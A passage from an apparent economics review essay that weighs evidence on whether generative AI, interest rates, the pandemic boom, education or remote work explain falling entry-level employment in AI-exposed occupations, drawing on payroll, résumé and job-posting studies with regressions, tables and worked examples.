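Among workers who stayed, base pay after inflation grew more slowly in more exposed jobs. The differences were small and appeared at all ages, but complementarity with experience predicts the opposite. Among new hires, starting pay for older workers rose modestly faster in exposed jobs, while for young workers it had no obvious relationship with exposure. The faster growth for older hires might mean that employers were competing harder for experience. Since new hires are different people each year, it might also mean that employers had become choosier and were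 hiring more accomplished people.

Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs where AI exposure is highest. If employers reward experienced staff mainly in these ways, the rewards would not appear in the ADP data. The results may also be muted because wages are slow to adjust. But employers are generally more reluctant to cut pay than to raise it, so slow adjustment would hide a fall in demand for beginners more than a rise in demand for experienced workers.

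Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, studied pay by seniority using Revelio data on 138 million US workers. They divided firms into fifths by how exposed their jobs were to AI in October 2022 and compared the top four fifths with the least exposed. Starting pay in new junior positions fell by 6.3% at the more exposed firms relative to the least exposed fifth. It fell by 5.9% in mid-level positions and did not change significantly in senior ones.

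The mid-level results fit poorly with the idea that AI rewards experience in general. Mid-level jobs made up a growing share of new positions at exposed firms, but their pay fell almost as much as junior pay. When a job's share of hiring grows while its pay falls, it usually means that more people can do the work. Azar and colleagues suggest that AI lets firms fill mid-level jobs with less educated workers, and that former juniors are also competing for them. The share of college graduates in new junior and mid-level positions did fall, so some of the drop in pay may reflect a change in who was hired rather than lower pay for the same person.

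Many of the salaries in Revelio's data are also estimates. When Revelio has no actual figure, it uses a statistical model to predict one from details such as job title, seniority, employer and location. This may partly explain why Azar and colleagues found a substantial fall in junior pay while the ADP records show almost none.

Lambert and Schindler used the same kind of partly estimated salaries to measure the gap between senior and junior starting pay. When they consider AI exposure alone, a one-standard-deviation increase goes with a gap 3 to 5 log points wider. When they also account for how common remote work is in each occupation, the link with AI disappears in one version of the analysis and turns slightly negative in the other, which compares senior and junior pay within the same firm and broad occupation. A wider gap would not by itself show that experienced workers had gained.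 In Azar and colleagues' results, for example, the gap widened because junior pay fell while senior pay stayed about the same.

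## Did the decline begin before generative AI could have caused it?

Generative AI did not start the slowdown in white-collar hiring. US employers began advertising fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. AI could still have deepened or prolonged the slowdown. Judging its effect requires knowing how much of the decline the earlier causes can explain.

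| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | Young workers' employment in exposed occupations peaks relative to less exposed ones |
| Early 2022 | Postings for software developers peak, and a less generous tax rule for research spending takes effect |
| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts raising interest rates |
| March–April 2022 | Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peak |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
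| March 2023 | Companies can start building ChatGPT's model into their own software |
| August 2023 | OpenAI releases a business version of ChatGPT with privacy and security assurances |

### Job postings

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that interest rates, not AI, were the main cause of the decline. Both are economists at Google, which sells generative AI and has a stake in the answer. They used 238 million US job postings collected by the data company Lightcast and the same exposure scores as the ADP study. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in spring 2022 and fell sharply through the rest of the year.

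They also think firms adopted AI too slowly to have caused the early decline. Almost half of the employment decline that the 2025 version of the ADP study reported for young software developers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses in a Census Bureau survey planned to use AI in production within six months. Employers could have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but that expectation can hardly explain a fall in job postings that began before ChatGPT.

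*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, shows a similar pattern using an exposure measure based partly on how people use Claude. Postings for exposed occupations started falling behind those for other occupations before 2022. There was no clear extra drop after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023.

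Both analyses also find that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. This is a problem for the replacement explanation, because junior postings should have fallen more if AI were replacing beginners. But the two results are not independent, because both use Lightcast's data and its labels for junior and senior jobs. Postings also don't show who gets the job, and in Lambert and Schindler's résumé data, entry-level hiring fell steeply while senior hiring rose.

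*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, found no reduction in postings at firms or in industries that use more AI. It covers total postings, so entry-level postings could still have fallen if firms advertised other jobs instead.

### How a hiring slowdown affects the youngest workers

A hiring slowdown can shrink the youngest group even if employers don't treat beginners any differently. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody for a year, the 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by 25%. Every older group stays the same size because younger workers age into it.

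Suppose everyone joins the occupation at 22 and employers permanently cut hiring by 20%. The youngest group is 5% smaller after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four, when it stops shrinking. A single drop in hiring can therefore produce a shortfall that widens for years. If the drop came in November 2022, the shortfall would be about 13% by July 2025 and 18% by June 2026, close to the 15% and 19% in the ADP data.

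This weakens one argument for AI as the cause, which is that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. The gap can grow steadily without a cause that keeps getting stronger, but only if hiring stays low. If high interest rates caused the drop in hiring, hiring should have started to recover as rates came down. The example also predicts that the gap will level off around the end of 2026 unless hiring falls further.

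Rodgers and Kassens make a broader version of this argument in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026). In a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, firms keep their workers but create few openings, which hurts people who don't have a job yet. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 3.5 percentage points among 18-to-24-year-olds and by 0.6 points among people aged 25 to 64.

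Their follow-up, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), estimates how much each of five factors contributed to a 3.23-point fall in the share of recent college graduates with a job. Falling job openings account for 2.64 points and growing demand for AI skills for 0.79. But the model implies that the decline of manufacturing raised graduate employment by 2.22 points, which is hard to believe, and the five factors together predict a fall of only 1.06 points. The AI measure counts postings that ask for AI skills, so it does not measure how much beginners' work AI does. If AI led firms to post fewer jobs, the model would attribute that effect to the business cycle.

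The larger problem with the business-cycle explanation is that a general slowdown would affect young people in all kinds of jobs, yet in the ADP data their employment grew in the less exposed occupations. A slowdown does not by itself explain why hiring slowed much more in the exposed ones.

### Unemployment claims and first jobs

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, looked for the turning point in unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For each of 22 broad occupation groups in each state and month, they divided the number of people receiving benefits by the number employed, which gives a rough measure of unemployment risk.

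Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually face a much lower risk of unemployment than other workers. This advantage grew during the pandemic, shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed occupations, the risk started rising before ChatGPT's release and then leveled off. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became publicly available in June 2022, but it can't explain why the risk also rose early for office staff and engineers.

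Frank and colleagues then tested whether interest rates account for the change. In simplified form, their model is

$$\log u_{ot}=\dots+b\,(E_o\times r_t)+c\,(E_o\times G_t)$$

where $u_{ot}$ is the risk of unemployment in occupation group $o$ at time $t$, $E_o$ is the group's AI exposure and $r_t$ is the Federal Reserve's interest rate. $G_t$ is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterward, and the dots stand for the model's other terms. Without the interest-rate term, $c$ is large and highly significant, which looks like an effect of AI. With it, $c$ is no longer significant, while $b$ is positive, meaning that higher rates go with more unemployment in exposed occupations.

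This is good evidence that a comparison starting in November 2022 can mistake an earlier change for an effect of AI. It is weaker evidence that interest rates caused that change. The national interest rate rose from near zero in early 2022 to over 5% in 2023. Because there is only one national rate, anything else that began in spring 2022 and lasted would fit the data about as well. Frank and colleagues say that their design identifies when the change happened but not what caused it.

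Like the California claims, these records provide little information about people looking for a first job. Early 2022 was also an unusually good time to have an exposed job, so part of the later rise was a return to normal. Frank and colleagues estimate that the risk after ChatGPT's release was similar to its level before the pandemic. Using more recent data, Hyman and colleagues at the California Policy Lab found no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. However, Frank and colleagues found that the risk in computer occupations rose after the release in a few states, including California.

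Their evidence on graduates is closer to the ADP gap. Using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, they compared each graduating class's share of job starts in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all job starts. If a class accounts for 10% of all job starts but only 9% of those in the most exposed occupations, its gap is −10%.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths in their first two years after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse at getting AI-exposed jobs, and their shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released. Neither class saw a sharp further drop at its release. Recent classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so the problem may not have been specific to AI exposure, though exposed jobs tend to pay more.

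Frank and colleagues also matched graduates to the syllabi of their university programs. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed tasks found their first jobs slightly faster, which would be surprising if AI had made those skills worthless. But the pay advantage of starting in a more exposed occupation shrank by about 70%, which suggests the skills had become less valuable. Graduates choose their own courses and occupations, so neither result shows that AI caused the change.

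### Interest rates

If interest rates caused the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations, it should shrink in a comparison of occupations equally sensitive to rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison using estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how employment in different occupations responded to monetary policy changes before 2020. The gap hardly changed, going from −17.9 to −17.8 percentage points.

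The control makes so little difference because, in these estimates, the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has low AI exposure. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study to argue that exposed occupations are more sensitive, because it found that monetary policy has larger effects on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But the study predates ChatGPT, and the tasks that were easy to automate then aren't necessarily the ones that language models do well.

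Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that information, finance, and professional and technical services are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

The estimates may miss this kind of sensitivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. They are also less detailed than the exposure scores and don't distinguish young workers from older ones, though the two groups may respond differently. The control therefore rules out the idea that exposed occupations suffered because they resemble construction, but not that higher rates made software and consulting firms stop hiring.

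Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* estimates how employment and hiring in each industry respond in the quarters after an unexpected change in monetary policy. Using unexpected changes matters because the Federal Reserve usually raises rates when the economy is strong, which would otherwise confuse cause and effect. Industries with high AI exposure were not particularly sensitive to these changes.

Tucker then added up the estimated effects of the actual interest-rate surprises through 2023. Together, they could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative employment decline by mid-2025. A quarter of the 12% decline in the most exposed industries would be about 3 percentage points. Tucker found no evidence that these surprises explain the rapid drop in hiring after ChatGPT's release. The calculation leaves out rate increases that people expected, so the full effect of higher rates could be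 larger.

In the within-firm estimates in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the gap for young workers becomes significant only in 2024. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede that the decline before then was probably due at least partly to other causes. A start in 2024 is also easier to reconcile with AI, since firms had had time to adopt it. But these estimates became less stable in the 2026 revision, so the exact date is unreliable.

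### The pandemic boom, technology firms and taxes

Employment among young workers in exposed occupations was unusually strong during the pandemic, and slumps often follow such booms. The table shows young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in approximate percentage points.

| Date | Relative employment |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 |
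| November 2022 | About 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 |

Of the 30-point fall since mid-2020, 13 points only reversed the earlier rise. Relative employment was back to its level before the rise in late 2022, but it kept falling for more than three years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were just the end of a boom, it should have stopped once it reached that level.

The decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative employment fell by about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 until the release and by about 0.4 points a month afterward.

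The similar speeds could still have different causes. Early in the pandemic, hiring fell less and departures fell more in exposed occupations, where many people could work from home, than in other jobs. Much of the rise in 2020 therefore came from a collapse in the other jobs, and much of the fall over the next two years probably came from their recovery. That recovery can't explain a decline to well below the level before the rise.

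Firms may also have hired so many beginners in 2021 and early 2022 that they needed fewer new ones for years afterward. But those beginners would mostly have been between 26 and 30 by June 2026, so if this explanation were right, employment in exposed occupations should be unusually strong for that age group. Instead, the group's employment grew about 5 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

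Technology doesn't account for the gap, although the boom and bust were largest there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get nearly the same estimate when they exclude computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they exclude technology firms.

This also counts against a tax explanation. Starting with the 2022 tax year, US firms had to deduct domestic research spending, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of immediately. Suppose a firm has $1 million in revenue and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most a fifth of the salaries in the first year, so it would owe tax on at least $800,000 it had already spent. This could easily discourage firms from hiring, but mainly developers and other research staff. It wouldn't explain a similar decline among, say, customer service representatives.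 Frank and colleagues, who raise the possibility, know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on employment.

### Education

Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The most exposed occupations employ many college graduates, while in the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths falls by half or more. The table shows how much less their employment grew in the most exposed fifth, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

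| Controls | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Both of these and remote work | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

With all the controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. For firms with records since 2018, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the data are compatible with both no gap and the full original gap. The estimate is this imprecise because too few occupations have similar shares of graduates but very different AI exposure.

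The smaller estimate could be the better one or an underestimate. In simplified form, the original gap splits into two parts:

$$-17.9=\underbrace{-9.1}_{\text{gap at equal graduate shares}}\;+\;\underbrace{(-8.8)}_{\text{part associated with graduate shares}}$$

Suppose first that the market for young graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were mostly between 16 and 19 when the pandemic began, and disrupted schooling may have left them less prepared for skilled work. AI would then explain none of the 8.8 points, and controlling for education would remove a confounder.

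AI may instead be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, and the exposure scores may measure this imperfectly. If so, an occupation's share of graduates would contain information about how well AI can do its work that the scores miss. The 8.8 points would then be part of AI's effect, and the control would wrongly remove them. Both cases produce the same estimates, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the results with and without the control as the ends of a range.

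Comparing occupations by their share of graduates helps a little to separate the effect of AI from that of a weak graduate job market. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed ones, which a weak graduate market can't easily explain. But where more than 70% have a degree, their employment fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. If AI were the main cause, the less exposed of these jobs should have held up better. So something besides AI exposure, at least as the scores measure it, seems to have hurt young graduates.

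Job losses were larger where people hand more tasks over to Claude. This is another argument for AI as a cause, since neither interest rates nor education obviously predicts that pattern. But the regression behind this result doesn't control for education, and it would be useful to know whether the pattern holds with that control.

### Comparison with earlier downturns

If the same pattern appeared before generative AI existed, other causes can produce it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked this with the unemployment insurance records that Tucker used. They examined what happened during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 in the industries that are most exposed to AI today.

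The table shows changes in employment in log points. Young workers are aged 22 to 24 and older workers 35 to 44. For the recent period, the change is from the year before ChatGPT's release to late 2025. All three columns cover the same 21 states.

| | 2001 | 2008–09 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
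| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The last row shows the triple difference, which is the young workers' gap between exposed and other industries minus the older workers' gap. It is nearly the same in all three periods. Two ordinary recessions produced a triple difference of this size, so it is not a sign of generative AI.

The recent period is still unusual in other ways. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both recessions, but their employment has held steady or risen slightly since 2022, and employment in other industries has grown for both age groups. Triple differences this large are also rare outside downturns: across 30 overlapping three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2007–09 recession, the middle 95% ranged from −8.4 to +8.3. Young workers in exposed industries have had a recession-sized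 setback without a recession. A general downturn is therefore a poor explanation, though a slump in particular sectors remains possible.

Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the AI exposure scores among industries 999 times. When they shuffled scores across all industries, a difference as large as the real one almost never appeared (p = 0.002). When they shuffled them only within broad sectors, so that accounting's score could go to legal services but not to a manufacturing industry, it appeared about 12% of the time. The evidence that AI exposure matters within a sector is therefore much weaker than the evidence that some sectors did worse than others. They also tried to test whether interest rates played a role, but their measure was too weak to rule it out.

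The decline appears later in the Current Population Survey. In Meng and Chen's occupation data, the triple difference averaged only −1.8 log points between November 2022 and June 2025, relative to the first ten months of 2022. From July 2025 to September 2026 it averaged −12.7. AI would explain such a late decline better than the interest rate increases of 2022 would. However, the survey could reliably detect only a change of about 11 log points or more in the earlier period, so it may have missed a smaller decline. The later estimate is also sensitive to weighting, and shrinks to −2.0 when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

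## Is remote work the cause?

Remote work outlasted the pandemic hiring boom. Americans worked from home on about 5% of workdays in 2019, more than 60% during the pandemic and still 25% in May 2026, according to economist David Deming's Forked Lightning article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Remote work is most common in office jobs, which are also the most exposed to AI. If remote work makes beginners less worth hiring, it could produce much of the same employment pattern without AI.

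### What beginners lose at a distance

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) studied software engineers at a large online retailer, where colleagues comment on each piece of code before it goes live. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked apart, so any difference between the teams that came from sitting together should have disappeared.

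Before the offices closed, engineers whose teams sat together received 1.92 more comments per program than engineers on split teams. This lead shrank by 1.47 comments once everyone worked remotely. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting near teammates raises feedback by 18.3%. New and younger engineers lost the most feedback. Even one distant new hire reduced feedback among teammates who still sat together, apparently because the whole team moved its meetings online.

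The feedback seems to have been useful. After the firm began requiring three days a week in the office, engineers on teams that sat together became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than those on scattered teams. The improvement in code quality was about twice as large for younger and newer engineers. But teaching takes time, and experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates.

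The firm also shifted its hiring toward older workers while the offices were closed and back toward younger ones after they reopened. For scattered teams, however, Emanuel (2026) reports in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* that the firm kept hiring more experienced people even after reopening. Interest rates or AI would not obviously cause that difference between teams at the same firm. Still, this is one company, and other kinds of office work may depend less on sitting together.

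### The value of a junior hire

Lambert and Schindler turn this mechanism into a model. A firm values a new worker for the profit they bring in now and, if they are a junior, for the senior they may become. In slightly simplified form, the values of a senior and a junior hire are

$$V_S=\frac{m_S-w_S}{r+\delta_S},\qquad V_J=\frac{m_J-\varphi m_S-w_J+\lambda V_S}{r+\lambda+\delta_J}$$

Here $m$ is the value of what a worker produces in a year, $w$ is the wage, $\delta$ is the yearly rate at which workers leave, and $r$ is the interest rate. Each junior takes up a fraction $\varphi$ of a senior's time and becomes a senior at a yearly rate $\lambda$. Remote work raises $\varphi$, because supervision is harder at a distance, and lowers $\lambda$, because juniors learn more slowly.

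Suppose a senior produces $150,000 a year, earns $120,000 and has a 10% chance of leaving each year. With a 5% interest rate, a senior hire is worth 30,000/0.15 = $200,000. A junior produces $90,000, earns $60,000, takes up 10% of a senior's time and has a 20% chance of leaving. If promotion takes four years on average ($\lambda=0.25$), a junior hire is worth

$$\frac{90{,}000-15{,}000-60{,}000+0.25\times200{,}000}{0.05+0.25+0.20}=130{,}000$$

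In the model, recruiting gets more expensive as a firm hires more people, so the firm hires each type of worker in proportion to that type's value. The last column assumes that juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit.

| Case | Value of a junior hire | Junior share of hires |
|---|---|---|
| Before remote work | $130,000 | 39% |
| Supervision takes 20% of a senior's time | $100,000 | 33% |
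| Promotion takes eight years | $107,000 | 35% |
| Both | $67,000 | 25% |

The evidence from the online retailer supports slower learning as an explanation more than it supports more time-consuming supervision. Seniors there wrote more code when they worked apart from their teammates, which suggests that they spent less time helping juniors.

The model also can't be used to show that remote work is the cause. If AI cut the value of a junior's own output by $15,000, the value of a junior hire would also fall to $100,000. Distinguishing between the two causes requires data on who was hired where.

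### Two exposures at once

Lambert and Schindler study 243 million new hires in Revelio's résumé data and 407 million job postings from Lightcast, covering the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. By 2025, the junior share of hires was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. Deming reads their chart as showing a drop of about 5 points before ChatGPT came out.

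They measure an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its job postings in 2021–22 that offered at least one remote day. For AI exposure, they use the scores by Eloundou and colleagues. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors near the bottom.

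In simplified form, the regression is

$$y_{it}=b_W(W_i\times P_t)+b_A(A_i\times P_t)+\dots+e_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the junior share of hires in an occupation and state, and $W_i$ and $A_i$ are its exposures to remote work and AI in standard deviations. $P_t$ is 0 in 2017–19 and 1 in 2023–25, and the dots stand for the model's other terms. Lambert and Schindler first include each exposure alone and then both together. They also repeat the analysis within firms, and with the share of postings that ask for three years of experience or less. The table gives the change in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, with standard errors in parentheses.

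| Outcome | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included | AI alone | AI, with remote work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hires, by state | −1.69 (0.24) | −1.42 (0.36) | −1.34 (0.27) | −0.41 (0.36) |
| Junior hires, by firm | −1.88 (0.42) | −1.57 (0.45) | −1.59 (0.51) | −0.45 (0.49) |
| Low-experience postings, by state | −1.04 (0.25) | −1.12 (0.31) | −0.63 (0.18) | +0.11 (0.19) |
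| Low-experience postings, by firm | −1.29 (0.13) | −1.17 (0.21) | −1.03 (0.19) | −0.15 (0.17) |

These estimates are averages over three years, and the effects are larger by the end. By 2025, a two-standard-deviation increase in either exposure, when the other is left out of the regression, predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires. Financial analysts' remote-work exposure is roughly two standard deviations higher than carpenters', so about one in every 20 hires of financial analysts would have switched from a junior to a senior worker, relative to carpenters.

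When both exposures are in the regression, the remote-work estimates hardly change, while the AI estimates shrink by more than two-thirds and are no longer statistically significant. If remote work matters and the regression leaves it out, AI gets credit for part of its effect:

$$b_A^{\text{alone}}=b_A+\rho\,b_W$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the exposures in the regression. The first row of the table implies that $\rho$ is about 0.66. The AI estimate of −1.34 is then roughly −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42), so more than two-thirds of what looked like an effect of AI came from its overlap with remote work.

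### How firmly the data separate the two

Because exposure to AI and exposure to remote work overlap so much, the joint regression depends on the occupations where they differ. Lawyers, for instance, rank higher on remote work than on AI, while receptionists rank higher on AI. Anything else that affected lawyers and receptionists differently could therefore bias the result.

The data also don't clearly establish that remote work had a larger effect than AI on hires. The two estimates in the first row differ by about 1 point, but because the exposures are so correlated, that difference has a standard error of roughly 0.65. The difference is clearer for postings.

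The result depends heavily on office and administrative jobs. Without them, the within-firm estimates for hires are −1.14 for remote work and −1.03 for AI, both statistically significant. The result also depends on how remote work is measured. When Lambert and Schindler used an older index of whether a job *can* be done from home, instead of how often employers offered remote work, the within-firm estimates for hires were about equal, at −1.22 for remote work and −1.23 for AI. However, remote work had the larger estimated effect in 21 of the 24 combinations of measures, outcomes and designs they tried, and the estimate for AI's effect on postings stayed close to zero even without office jobs.

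Another problem is that remote-work exposure may be measured better than AI exposure. The remote-work measure records what employers offered, while the AI scores are guesses about what AI could do. When two causes are correlated, a regression tends to attribute some of the effect of the worse-measured one to the better-measured one.

To check this, Lambert and Schindler simulated a world in which AI caused the whole decline in junior hiring and remote work caused none of it. They added random noise to the AI scores and ran the regression 500 times at each noise level. They then counted how often the results resembled the real data, with a significant remote-work estimate at least three times as large as an insignificant AI estimate. Even when the scores contained as much noise as signal, this happened in only 4.8% of runs.

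Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it. At that noise level, the typical run showed a remote-work effect of −0.79 even though the true effect was zero. That is more than half of the estimate from the real data. Lambert and Schindler also used two other AI measures to correct the scores for noise. This roughly doubled the AI estimate for hires, to −0.81, but the standard error was 0.74. The same correction gave nonsensical results for other AI measures, so it is weak evidence.

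### Firms that offered remote work

Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that advertised at least one remote or hybrid job in 2021–22 with firms that advertised none, matching them on their occupations' exposure to AI and to remote work. The junior share of hires fell 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs, or 1.0 point more after further adjustment for both exposures.

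The comparison between firms is more convincing than the one between occupations, because the firms employ people in similar kinds of jobs. But Deming cites research by Gregor Schubert showing that firms that took up remote work during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable data on actual AI use, so some of the effect they attribute to remote work could come from AI.

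Remote work does not fit the timing perfectly either. It peaked in 2020, but the junior share of hires dipped only modestly in 2020–21 and fell most after late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers adjusted their hiring once emergency remote-work arrangements had become permanent. Employers were also short of workers in 2021 and may have hired beginners they would otherwise have turned down.

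In the University of Warwick's *Remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* (2026), Schindler says that AI "may well still matter for junior hiring" but was not the main cause of the slowdown after the pandemic. Lambert adds that because hybrid work has benefits, the findings are not an argument for ordering everyone back to the office.

### The Stanford reply

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the same remote-work measure to their regressions on the ADP payroll records, and their estimates changed little. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

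| Control | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| How often employers offer remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |

The study also found that among jobs people can't do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. The exposed workers in this group include bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Remote work could affect them indirectly, since an office with fewer people in it needs fewer receptionists, but it can't have made them much harder to train, because they have to be on site.

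Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran Lambert and Schindler's regression on the ADP data, with the junior share of hires as the outcome, and got the opposite result. These are the estimates for 2025, relative to 2019, in percentage points per standard deviation:

| Exposure | Alone | Both included |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.06 (0.30) | −1.52 (0.38) |
| Remote work | −0.32 (0.31) | +0.59 (0.30) |

However, using 2019 as the starting point makes the AI effect look larger. With both exposures included, the AI estimate for 2018 is −0.59, so the junior share rose in AI-exposed occupations between 2018 and 2019. Measured from 2018, the decline by 2025 would be about 0.9 points instead of 1.5.

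### Why the two studies disagree

The main results of the two studies concern different outcomes, and each can change without the other. Suppose an occupation normally hires 60 juniors and 40 seniors a year:

| Case | Junior hires | Senior hires | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Employers cut all hiring by a quarter | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| More seniors move between employers | 60 | 60 | 50% |

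In the second row, the number of young people employed falls, but the junior share of hires doesn't change. In the third, the junior share falls even though no junior has lost an opportunity. Remote work could contribute to the third case by letting experienced people take jobs far from home. Deming notes that less than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace in 2019, while more than 12% of new hires do today. The third case can't fully explain the résumé data, because the number of junior hires also fell steeply. But both studies could be right, because AI may have reduced hiring in exposed occupations while remote work shifted the remaining hires toward seniors.

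A likely reason the same regression gives opposite results in the two datasets is that they define juniors differently. The different outcomes don't explain it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined juniors by age, while Revelio assigns seniority from job title and work history. By Revelio's definition, about two-thirds of US hires in 2019 were junior, so the category covers far more than people starting their careers.

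This could matter most for office clerks. If Revelio counts nearly every receptionist as junior, the junior share of receptionist hires stays close to 100% even if employers hire 45-year-olds instead of 23-year-olds. An occupation with high AI exposure and little remote work would then appear unaffected, which would push the AI estimate toward zero. This might explain why the AI estimate for hires grows when Lambert and Schindler leave out office jobs. Researchers could test this by defining juniors by age in the résumé data.

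Differences in coverage may matter too, since ADP's records include few small firms and résumé sites relatively few clerks.

### Unemployment among young graduates

Emanuel and colleagues also looked for an effect of remote work in the Current Population Survey. Unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, but fell from 1.9% to 1.8% among older graduates. Young graduates' unemployment rose by almost 1 percentage point in jobs that can be done remotely, such as software engineering. In jobs that can't be done remotely, such as mechanical engineering, the unemployment gap between younger and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal.

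Emanuel and colleagues calculate from this that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. If the same share applied to the 0.6-point increase above, remote work would explain about 0.4 points of it.

Emanuel calls the figure a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". It attributes the difference to remote work, but the difference could have other causes, such as the slump in technology hiring, which also hit young people in remote-friendly jobs. The difference remains when Emanuel and colleagues hold AI exposure constant, and it appeared before generative AI was widespread, so AI is unlikely to explain how it began. But the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because the survey classifies people by their last job.

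### Remote work first, then AI

Deming thinks remote work and AI are compatible explanations for weaker entry-level employment. An entry-level office job combines routine work, such as building spreadsheets, with training from senior colleagues, and the value of the routine work helps cover the cost of the training. In this account, remote work weakened the training because senior colleagues teach less at a distance, and AI then made it cheaper to do the routine work without a junior employee.

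Remote work may also have made that routine work easier to hand to AI. When colleagues could no longer talk across a desk, firms had to put more of their work into support tickets, shared documents and chat threads. A manager who used to explain a monthly report in person might now write out the steps, which an AI system can also follow. Deming compares this to shipping containers, which standardized cargo so that cranes could move it automatically.

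The earlier example shows how two causes can combine. Suppose a firm has to spend $90,000 to recruit and equip a junior. If remote work delays promotion to eight years, a junior hire is worth $107,000. If AI instead cuts the value of the junior's output by $15,000, the hire is worth $100,000. The firm still hires in either case. If both happen, the hire is worth only $67,000 and the firm stops hiring. Asking what share of the lost job was due to each cause would be misleading, because removing either one would bring the job back.

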